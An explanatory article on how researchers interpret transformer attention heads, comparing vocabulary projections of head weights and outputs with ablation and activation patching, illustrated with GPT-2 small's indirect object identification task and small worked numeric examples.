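# Attention heads: what projections onto the vocabulary show and what interventions on the full model show

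## What is an attention head, and how does its output reach the prediction?

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Attention heads contribute to that prediction by carrying information from one place in the text to another. Much of what researchers know about individual heads comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

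Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks into parts a person can understand, describe an attention head in two ways. They can project its weights or its output onto the model's vocabulary to see which words it favours, or they can change the head inside the running model and measure how the prediction changes. The two descriptions often agree, and following a single prompt through the model helps show why they sometimes don't.

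### From text to scores

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues investigated how GPT-2 small correctly continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave", and noted that a simple rule solves it: collect the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one left. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applies the same task to very small models.

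GPT-2 first splits the text into tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. This prompt has 14 tokens, including the comma. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum of vectors at each token position that every layer reads from and writes to. The prompt has 14 tokens, so it has 14 of these sums. A layer reads by multiplying the current vector by a matrix of learned weights, and writes by adding a vector to the sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it. Whatever a layer adds stays in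 the sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

Each layer of GPT-2 adds to the stream in two rounds. The attention heads go first, and they are the only components that bring in information from other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Before each round, the model normalises a copy of the vector by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation and applying a learned rescaling. Normalisation keeps training stable, but it complicates the calculations used to interpret the model.

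After the last layer, only the residual stream at the final token, "to", determines the next word. The model normalises that vector again and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that produces one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

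At the final "to", a head weights 14 vectors, the one at that position and the 13 before it, then transforms the weighted mixture and adds the result to the stream.

The weighting works as follows. The head multiplies the vector at the current position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies each available vector by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by a constant, is that position's score. A softmax over the scores yields the attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. To produce its output, the head multiplies each available vector by a third matrix, $W_V$, takes the average of the results using the attention weights, and multiplies by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, which brings the result back to 768 numbers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, merge the four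 matrices into two. With $x_j$ for the normalised vector at position $j$, written as a row, and $d_h$ for the length of a query, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ and the head's output at $i$ are

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV},$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T}$ and $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. The first product is the QK circuit, the part of the head's weights that decides which positions it attends to. The second is the OV circuit, which decides what the head writes, given where it attends.

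Queries, keys and values in GPT-2 small are each 64 numbers long. So although $W_{OV}$ is a 768 by 768 matrix, a head can read from at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions and write to at most 64. Two heads can therefore write to the same stream and hardly interact.

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the two circuits as separable. They imagine running the model once to record every head's attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In a model with attention heads but no MLPs, and ignoring normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Once a position has its weight, the QK circuit has no further influence on what the head writes.

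The indirect object task illustrates how the two circuits work together. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer. Wang and colleagues found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which they named name movers, attend from the final "to" back to the right name, with an average weight of 0.59. The heads then write a vector that raises that name's logit. Their OV circuits copy names in general, and would have promoted "John" if the attention had fallen on "John". The copying therefore explains the right answer only in combination with the attention.

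### The prediction as a sum

Textbook descriptions of attention stack the results of a layer's heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into a block per head gives exactly the same numbers, as Elhage and colleagues show, and it makes each head's output a separate addition to the stream. MLPs only add as well. So the final residual stream at the last position of GPT-2 small is, bias terms aside,

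$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{11}\sum_{h=0}^{11} \text{head}_{l,h} + \sum_{l=0}^{11} \text{MLP}_l .$$

The sum has one term for the embedding, 144 for the heads and 12 for the MLPs. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results, so every logit is the sum of 157 contributions, one per component.

The final normalisation stands between the sum and the unembedding, and many presentations leave it out, the primer by Ferrando and colleagues among them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, keep it in. They worked with a 7-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which uses a simpler normalisation than GPT-2, but the reasoning carries over. Everything the normalisation does is linear except the division by the vector's overall scale, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ stays at the value it had when the model ran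 on the prompt, the split is exact, and the logit of token $t$ is

$$\text{logit}(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\big(x_0 + \textstyle\sum \text{head}_{l,h} + \sum \text{MLP}_l\big)\cdot u_t + c_t,$$

with $u_t$ for the token's unembedding vector (after absorbing the linear parts of the normalisation) and $c_t$ for a constant that is the same on every prompt. The catch is that $\sigma$ depends on all 157 terms together. Change one head, and the scale on every other term shifts a little.

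This sum depends on the standard residual connection, which some 2026 models no longer use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a stream that is several vectors wide. At each layer, the model computes a small matrix from the current state and uses it to mix these parallel streams before adding the layer's output. A head's output therefore reaches the end only after the later layers' mixing matrices have reweighted it. The mixing may be mild in practice. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) finds that the four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash exchange information mainly in early layers, while layers 22 to 42 mostly carry each stream forward separately.

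A different design, Attention Residuals, replaces the plain sum with a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs, using weights that vary by token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports using a version of it. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not extend naturally to several. The founding experiments in this line of research, done between 2022 and 2024 on GPT-2, Pythia and Chinchilla models, all concern the plain sum.

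### Scoring the answer

To measure how much a head helps predict "Mary", Wang and colleagues mainly used the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Across 100,000 test sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the mean probability of the right name was only 49%.

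These figures fit together once the logit difference is put in terms of probabilities. The softmax divides all the exponentiated logits by the same total, and that total cancels in a ratio:

$$\text{logit(Mary)} - \text{logit(John)} = \log\frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})}.$$

A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", so most of the probability that doesn't go to "Mary" must go to words that are neither name. The logit difference measures how strongly the model favors one name over the other, not how likely it is to predict a name at all. A component that raises both names' logits equally therefore doesn't change it.

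Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a further reason to use the logit difference, which is that the components' contributions to it add up. Up to normalisation, it is the final stream multiplied by one fixed vector, $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$, so each component contributes a single number. They imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. This adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only when the two names swap rank.

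The measure increases equally whether the logit for "Mary" rises or the logit for "John" falls, so an intervention that simply damages the model can increase it by lowering the logit for "John" if the model was leaning towards "John" to begin with. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the measure more than the alternatives, but advise checking the two logits separately.

### Two routes to the output

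A head can influence the prediction directly, through its own term in the sum, and indirectly, through later layers that read the stream it has written to. In a model with a single layer, the head's output appears twice in the formula for the logits, once as its own term and once inside the MLP's term, as part of the MLP's input. In GPT-2 small, the output of a head in the first layer is part of the input to all 11 layers above it. That output can change where a later head attends, through the later head's query or keys, or what information the later head moves, through its values.

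Suppose a researcher replaces a head's output on the "Mary" prompt with something else, such as zeros. The total effect is the change in the logit difference when the model recomputes everything after the head. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output, so that only the head's own term differs. The indirect effect is the part of the head's influence that passes through later components. Researchers commonly calculate it by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect, as in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025).

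Suppose removing a head takes away its own contribution of 1 point of logit difference, and a later head that relied on it then contributes 2 points less. The direct effect is −1, the indirect effect is −2, and the total is −3. The direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs.

Some heads have no direct effect. McGrath and colleagues observe that only components writing at the last token position can have one, because the model predicts the next word by applying the unembedding to that position's stream alone. In the "Mary" prompt, the evidence that John is the wrong answer first appears at the second "John", four tokens before the end. A head that detects the repetition there writes into that token's stream, and that information can reach the output only if a later head carries it to the final "to". The rule that solves the task depends on detecting the repetition, but the head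 that detects it adds no term to the sum at the last position.

The terms are easy to compute. One run of the model gives all 144 head outputs, and one multiplication turns each of them into a number for "Mary" against "John" or into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Measuring total effects requires at least one more run per head and a decision about what to put in the head's place. The question is when we can infer a head's role in the model from its own term in the sum.

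## How is a head projected onto the vocabulary, and what does that leave out?

To read a head's own term in the sum, a researcher multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This is called direct logit attribution, and it starts from the head's output on one particular prompt. Any vector of the right length can be multiplied by that matrix, so a researcher can also project a head's weights before the model has processed any prompt. This weight projection starts from the OV circuit alone. Both procedures are called vocabulary projection.

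### From the logit lens to single heads

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as if that layer were the last, and called the method the logit lens. By the middle of the network, the stream often decoded to a reasonable guess at the next token, which later layers refined.

The logit lens shows what the residual stream contains but not which component put it there. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021 that, because the stream is a sum of many components' outputs, it is more natural to multiply out the weights and look at how each part of the sum connects to the logits. They also traced each head's path back to the embeddings of the tokens it attends to, which turned the head's weights into a table with attended tokens on one side and output tokens on the other.

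Their models had at most two layers and no MLPs. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to all the weights of full-size models, mainly GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. The paper examined a few hand-picked heads and found tables organised around gender, geography, spelling and parts of speech. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) computed the tables for every head in six models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1 70B.

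### A table computed from the weights

Suppose a head puts all its attention on one position, and the residual stream there holds nothing but the embedding of a token $s$, written as the row vector $e_s$. The head writes $e_s W_{OV}$. Multiplying by the unembedding $U$ gives $e_s W_{OV} U$, which has one number for each token in the vocabulary. Doing this for every possible $s$ at once gives the weight projection

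$$M = E\, W_{OV}\, U,$$

where $E$ has one embedding per row and $U$ has one unembedding vector per column. For GPT-2 small, $M$ has about 50,000 rows and as many columns, or some 2.5 billion entries for each of the 144 heads. Researchers rarely build it in full. Its rank is at most 64, so they keep it as a product of thin matrices and compute the rows they need.

The entry $M_{s,t}$ is the amount by which the head would raise the logit of $t$ if it attended only to $s$, before the final normalisation. A row therefore lists everything the head promotes or suppresses when it attends to one token. A column lists the tokens that raise or lower one particular output. The diagonal contains the effect of each token on its own logit, so large positive values there indicate copying. (Papers that write vectors as columns use $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ for the same table, with rows and columns swapped.)

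Dar and colleagues arrive at nearly the same formula without assuming that the stream holds a plain embedding. Take any stream vector $x$ and describe it by its vocabulary scores, $xU$. If $U^{+}$ is a right inverse of $U$, so that $UU^{+}$ is the identity, then

$$x W_{OV} U = (xU)\,(U^{+} W_{OV} U).$$

The second bracket converts scores going into the head into scores coming out. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so $U = E^{\mathsf T}$, and replacing the exact inverse $U^{+}$ with the transpose of $U$ gives back $E W_{OV} U$. Researchers make this replacement because they can't read 50,000 scores and keep only the highest few, which represent the original vector poorly when the exact inverse produced them. The transpose works better in GPT-2 medium. With this replacement, the derivation covers any stream vector, but only approximately.

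Even a few rows of $M$ are a lot to read, so it helps to summarise the matrix. Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues to get a single number for how strongly a head copies. An eigenvector of $M$ is a weighted combination of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means that the head responds to that combination by raising the logits of the same combination. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, and the nonzero ones are quick to compute because they are also the eigenvalues of a 64 by 64 matrix. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied. The measure can mislead, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits. Elhage and colleagues also noticed heads in somewhat larger models that copy the gender, number or tense of nearby words rather than the words themselves.

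The diagonal can also be mostly negative. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) computed a version of the table for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

For other relations, Elhelo and Geva collect pairs such as France and Paris, then count how often the second token is among the top 10 entries in the first token's row for GPT-2, or the top 25 for Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. They classify a head as implementing the relation if at least 15% of the pairs pass this test, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. A head can therefore count as a country-to-capital head even if it misses the capital for five out of six countries.

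This only finds relations that someone thought to test. Dar and colleagues instead looked at the largest entries anywhere in $M$, but tokens with long embedding vectors tend to dominate that list. Elhelo and Geva pick the tokens whose embeddings the head's weights amplify most relative to their original length, $\lVert e_s W_{OV}\rVert / \lVert e_s\rVert$, and read the largest entries in those tokens' rows. In GPT-2 XL, on average only about 1% of the mappings in either list are in both, so what a head appears to do can depend heavily on which part of its table someone reads.

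### Attribution on one prompt

Direct logit attribution takes the head's actual output at the last position $i$ from one run of the model. With the final scale $\sigma$ fixed at its value in that run, the head's direct contribution to the logit of $t$ is

$$\text{DLA}(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}\, u_t .$$

Replacing $u_t$ with $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$ gives the contribution to the logit difference. Elhage and colleagues computed a quantity of this kind in 2021, when they plotted how much an induction head raised the logit of each next word in the opening of a Harry Potter book. (An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it.)

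Each term in the sum belongs to one source position, so the method also shows where in the prompt a head's contribution came from. Two papers from July 2026 rely on this. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds up the terms over a system instruction and over a conflicting user request, to find heads through which the user's text has more influence. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) looks for heads that retrieve an answer from a long document. For each head, it measures the contribution to the correct token that comes from the relevant passage, then subtracts the contribution that comes from the rest of the text, adjusted for length. This excludes heads that favour the answer wherever they attend.

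Attention weights alone are a poor guide to what a head contributes to the output. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is a person named Yuki. One gives the phrase an attention weight of 0.30 but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", while the other gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the logit for "Yuki".

The two projections are closely related. If every $x_j$ really were the plain embedding of the token $s_j$ at that position, direct logit attribution would reduce to

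$$\text{DLA}(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, M_{s_j,\,t},$$

an average of rows of $M$, weighted by attention and divided by the scale.

### An example with three tokens

Take a model with two dimensions and a vocabulary of three tokens. The embeddings are $(1,0)$ for Mary, $(0,1)$ for John and $(-1,-1)$ for milk. The head's $W_{OV}$ is twice the identity, so it doubles whatever it reads, and $U$ is the transpose of $E$. Then $M = 2EE^{\mathsf T}$:

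| Attended token | Effect on Mary | Effect on John | Effect on milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| John | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| milk | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The largest number in each row is on the diagonal, so this is a copying head. The weights double all three vectors, so the head copies milk no more strongly than the names. The entry for milk is 4 because milk has a longer embedding, which is the distortion that Elhelo and Geva correct for.

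Suppose the head attends to Mary with weight 0.7, John with 0.2 and milk with 0.1, and let $\sigma$ be 1. The weighted average of the embeddings is $(0.6, 0.1)$. Doubling it gives $(1.2, 0.2)$, which adds 1.2 to the logit for Mary and 0.2 to the logit for John. The head therefore directly contributes +1.0 to the logit difference.

If we swap the first two attention weights, the head writes $(0.2, 1.2)$ and contributes −1.0. It now opposes the right answer instead of supporting it, even though $M$ hasn't changed.

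### What each projection misses

$M$ leaves out other things besides the attention weights. Direct logit attribution includes more of what happened in the run, but neither projection includes what later layers do with the head's output.

| Omission | Weight projection | Direct logit attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Missing | Included for the prompt, but not explained |
| What earlier layers added to the input | Missing | Included |
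| Later components that read the output | Missing | Missing |
| Changes in the final scale | Missing | Missing |
| The head's bias terms | Usually missing | Included if the researcher uses the full output |
| Content that no token expresses | Unreadable | Unreadable |

**Attention.** A row of $M$ applies only when the head attends to that row's token, and $M$ doesn't show when that happens. A head could have a perfect row for every name and never attend to one. Elhage and colleagues therefore pair the OV table with a second table for the QK circuit, which gives the attention score for each pair of tokens. Even together, the tables describe only a limited kind of rule, because what the head promotes depends only on the token it attends to. If one head raises both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it must also raise "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". In layers above the first, the query and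 key also contain what earlier layers wrote, so a token-by-token attention table is an approximation too.

**Inputs.** By the tenth layer, the stream at "Mary" is the original embedding plus everything that nine layers have added. In the three-token model, suppose an earlier head has copied John into Mary's position, which now holds $(1,1)$. With the original attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the head writes $(1.2, 1.6)$ and contributes −0.4 to the logit difference. Combining $M$ with the attention weights would still give +1.0. Direct logit attribution gives the correct −0.4 because it uses the head's actual input.

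**Later components.** Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, gives a compact way to see what both projections miss here. Leave out normalisation, call the head's output $a$, and let $R(a)$ stand for everything that the later parts of the model compute. Then

$$\text{logits} = aU + R(a)U .$$

Both projections cover only the first term. Wendler calls the second term the indirect effect, but later layers would write something even without the head. The head is therefore responsible only for how that term changes when $a$ changes. This change can cancel the direct effect if a later component writes the negative of what the head wrote.

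Removing a head also changes $\sigma$, the normalisation scale, which direct logit attribution holds fixed. If the rest of the model contributes 3 to the logit difference before normalisation, the head contributes 1, and $\sigma$ is 2, then the logit difference is 2 and the head's share of it is 0.5. If removing the head lowers $\sigma$ to 1.8, the logit difference falls to 3/1.8, or 1.67. The drop is 0.33 instead of 0.5, even though no later component has responded to the removal.

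A weight projection also leaves out the normalisation of the head's input, which has a different scale at each position. Dividing a whole row of $M$ by a number doesn't change the ranking of output tokens within that row, but it makes comparing the sizes of entries in different rows less reliable.

**Biases.** In GPT-2, each head adds a learned bias vector $b_V$ to its values. The attention weights sum to one, so the averaged values contain exactly one copy of $b_V$ wherever the head attends. The head therefore writes the constant vector $b_V W_O$ on every prompt, and $M$ does not include this vector. If it were $(0, 0.5)$ in the three-token model, it would lower the head's contribution to Mary over John by 0.5 every time. The attention layer also has an output bias, but all the heads in the layer share it, so it can't be attributed to any one head.

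A head may write information that later layers use but that doesn't correspond to any word, such as a token's position in the text. Elhelo and Geva note that their method would probably also miss idioms, because a table of token pairs has no entry for a phrase. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings in large models are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for other information.

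Multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix produces a ranked list of tokens even when the vector has nothing to do with tokens, so someone has to judge whether the list has a meaningful pattern. Elhelo and Geva used GPT-4o for this and told it to report when it found no pattern. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, it described a pattern for 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, depending on the layer, but for only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Human raters agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. The low share in early layers doesn't show that heads there do little, since it is also consistent with the idea that they compute general-purpose features for later layers.

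### Better inputs and folded normalisation

The most widely used correction to $M$ concerns the input. McDougall and colleagues suspected that raw embeddings are the wrong input to use in GPT-2 small, because the same matrix has to serve as both embedding and unembedding. They ran the model on 3,000 documents and deleted the original embedding from the stream just after the first MLP had added its output. The average prediction error fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers evidently don't depend on the raw embedding, so most of their information about a token's identity must come from what the first layer added to the stream.

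McDougall and colleagues therefore replace $E$ with an effective embedding, the output of the first MLP for each token when the first layer's attention is switched off:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \text{MLP}_0(E)\, W_{OV}\, U .$$

The result still has one row per token and needs no prompt, but it also still ignores context. To measure the effect of ignoring context, researchers took cases where head 10.7 was especially useful and kept only the part of its key input that lay along the effective embedding. The head's attention to the tokens it had focused on fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21.

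A more elaborate substitute did somewhat better. They ran the model with each token able to attend only to itself and to the start of the text, then recorded the stream just before head 10.7. The median fall with this input was 0.06. These tests concern where the head attends, not what it writes. But the OV circuit reads the same stream, so $M_{\text{eff}}$ is likely to miss part of the circuit's input too.

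Normalisation is easier to deal with, up to a point. Everything in GPT-2's final normalisation except the division by $\sigma$ can move into the unembedding and the constant. With $C$ for the fixed matrix that subtracts the mean and $\Gamma$ for the diagonal matrix of learned multipliers,

$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, x_{\text{final}}\,(C\,\Gamma\,U) + \text{constant}.$$

A projection that uses $C\Gamma U$ instead of $U$ accounts for the learned rescaling. The same rewriting works for the normalisation before each head. McDougall and colleagues processed all of GPT-2 small's weights this way without changing the model's output probabilities.

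Many papers skip normalisation. Dar and colleagues ignore it when they project weights and report that the results look fine, and Zeng and colleagues leave it out of their derivation. Leaving out the division by $\sigma$ does no harm when comparing heads on a single prompt, because every head's term has the same divisor, but leaving out $\Gamma$ can change the ranking of tokens. Rewriting the weights cannot remove $\sigma$, because it depends on the prompt.

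### Learned translators

A different kind of remedy addresses the assumption behind both projections, that vectors in the middle of the model encode information in the same way as its output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this assumption the primary limitation of vocabulary projection. The assumption clearly fails in some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives implausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. On one passage, the lens produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

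The paper attributes this to representational drift, meaning that the same feature can have a different direction in different layers. Its solution, the tuned lens, learns a translation for each layer. With $h$ for the stream at that layer and $\eta$ for the final normalisation, the translated prediction is

$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(\eta(hL + b)\,U\big).$$

Training adjusts the matrix $L$ and the vector $b$ to make the prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. The logit lens is the special case in which $L$ is the identity and $b$ is zero.

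The tuned lens decodes the whole residual stream, while a variant called Attention Lens learns a separate decoder for each head. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* that a full set of these decoders can have more parameters than the model itself. They reduced the number of parameters by restricting each $L$ to the identity plus a low-rank correction, which allowed them to train 482 lenses for the 80-layer LLaMA-3.3-70B. Early layers remain the hardest to decode, and in GPT-2 small even a lens with an unrestricted $L$ matches the model's final output worst there.

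Researchers can also use a translator to correct direct logit attribution, by passing a head's output through the translation for its layer before applying the unembedding. Gema and colleagues ran this kind of check on Gemma 3 27B. Their scores had been highest for heads in late layers, which might have been an artefact of assuming that a head's output goes straight to the logits. After the correction, the high scores were still concentrated in late layers.

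It is less clear what a translated score measures. The translator is trained to predict the final output, so it can learn that a certain direction in layer 10 usually precedes a certain word, even if later layers contribute most to producing that word. Pettyjohn and colleagues cite this tendency to "skip ahead" as a known drawback, and stress that lenses, being observational, don't establish causes by themselves. In their case studies, the components where a behaviour was easiest to read were not necessarily the best places to change it.

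A newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, needs no training. It measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the residual stream at a given layer. This takes later layers into account more directly, but the measurement is still an average over many texts and covers only small changes.

Translators can also fail to reveal relevant words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which push a model towards carrying out a task when added to its residual stream. The logit lens can't decode these vectors, and a tuned lens made almost no difference, though it could have recovered the answer if they encoded it in a rotated form. The largest improvement, in a Mistral base model, raised the share of relevant words among the top 50 tokens from 3.4% to 5.3%.

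That result is weaker evidence than it looks because the translators had a diagonal $L$, which can scale each dimension but can't rotate anything. The paper chose this restriction so that the lens couldn't learn to classify the answers by itself, and acknowledges that a less restricted test could still overturn the finding.

*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) uses the weights of attention heads to translate the vectors that a model computes for parts of an image into words, without training a separate translator. The logit lens alone decodes these vectors poorly. The method first multiplies each vector by a matrix made from the weights of selected heads, then by the unembedding, which focuses the logit lens on the relevant subspace. It ignores which layer each head belongs to and skips the processing that later layers would normally apply to the heads' output, but it still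 produces interpretable words.

### Reading weights without a table of token pairs

Other recent work also analyses weights but does not use $M$. One approach uses the singular value decomposition, which splits $W_{OV}$ into pairs of directions, one that the head reads and one that it writes, ordered by strength. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies it to individual heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B and multiplies the resulting directions by the unembedding to see which tokens they favour. This reduces a head to a few short lists of tokens. Elhelo and Geva object that earlier work of this type leaves out the mapping from inputs to outputs, which distinguishes a head that turns countries into capitals from one that merely handles place names.

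*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) projects every token's unembedding vector onto the subspace that a head's weights span, and treats the tokens whose vectors keep the most length as typical of the head. Length has no sign, so a head that copies names and a head that suppresses them could get the same list of tokens.

Both methods still describe a head in terms of single tokens. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses passages of text instead. It takes the three strongest singular directions from each of a head's query, key, value and output matrices. Since a singular vector has no preferred sign, it treats the two opposite directions as separate features, which makes 12,288 features for a model with 512 heads. It then runs the model on 5 million tokens of ordinary text, collects the 16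 examples that activate each feature most, and has a language model write an explanation of the feature. It tests each explanation on a second set of 28 examples, 8 that activate the feature and 20 random ones. Passages can reveal a pattern that no single word expresses, but finding them requires running the model on a large amount of text, which projecting the weights does not.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares heads without projecting them onto the vocabulary. It measures how much the subspaces that different heads read from overlap, and how much the subspaces they write to overlap. Heads seem to read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones, though the paper describes the effect as very weak. This kind of comparison can find heads that share a channel no token list would show, but finding out what passes through the channel requires another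 method.

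## How is a head's effect measured in the running model?

To include the response of later layers in the measurement, researchers change a head's output while the model runs, let every later component recompute, and compare the new prediction with the original. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to the attention heads of language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias. They took it from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for dividing the effect of a cause, such as a drug, among the routes by which it reaches an outcome.

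### Ablation

An ablation experiment removes a head to see how much worse the model does without it. For the "Mary" prompt, the steps are:

1. Run the model and record the logit difference.
2. Run it again on the same prompt, but overwrite the head's output as soon as the model has computed it. Everything after the head recomputes from the changed stream.
3. Subtract the first logit difference from the second.

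Zero ablation overwrites the output with zeros. Testing every head in GPT-2 small this way takes 145 runs per prompt.

GPT-2's code multiplies the stacked results of a layer's 12 heads by one large matrix, which mixes the heads together. Removing one head requires setting its 64 numbers to zero before that multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that made the easy mistake of zeroing 64 of the 768 numbers that come out of the multiplication, which removes a little of every head. On a task where GPT-2 small had to repeat a sequence of words, the effects measured by the two methods for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

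Even a correct zero ablation shows only that the prediction gets worse without the head. On fresh examples, removing one of Huang's top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, against 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. But removing them also hurt the model on unrelated arithmetic problems. The damage on the copying task exceeded the damage on arithmetic by 0.139 at first and by 0.056 in a larger rerun, where random sets of heads produced a gap at least as large about a quarter of the time. Some of the damage may therefore not have been specific to copying.

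A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so removing a head always means replacing its output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, which may be a value the head never produces, and later components may rely on the head's average output as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, perhaps for this reason, and switched to mean ablation, which uses the head's average output over a set of reference prompts. These prompts had the same sentence structure as the originals but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. The researchers averaged separately for each sentence template so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. A name mover's average output therefore still contains the information that a name comes next, but not which name.

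A head's output on a prompt $x$ can be written as $\text{head}(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average output and $\delta(x)$ is the rest. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains. Resample ablation replaces $\delta(x)$ with $\delta(x')$ by inserting the head's output on another prompt $x'$. A single random prompt gives a noisy result, so researchers repeat the run with several prompts and average the effects; McGrath and colleagues used 15.

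Mean ablation averages the head's outputs before running the rest of the model, while resample ablation averages the effects afterwards. The results can differ because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose the head outputs 0 on one of two reference prompts and 2 on the other, and a later neuron adds to the logit only the amount by which the head's output exceeds 1. Mean ablation inserts 1, so the neuron adds nothing. Resample ablation inserts 0 in one run and 2 in the other, so the neuron adds 0.5 on average.

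### Activation patching

With activation patching, the replacement comes from a prompt that the researcher has chosen to differ from the original in one specific way. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the head's output.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome".
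3. Run the corrupted prompt again with the saved output in place of the head's own, and see how far the prediction moves towards "Paris".

They report the result as a fraction of the distance between the two prompts:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where LD is the logit difference. A value of 1 means that the one head restored the clean behaviour completely, and 0 means that it made no difference.

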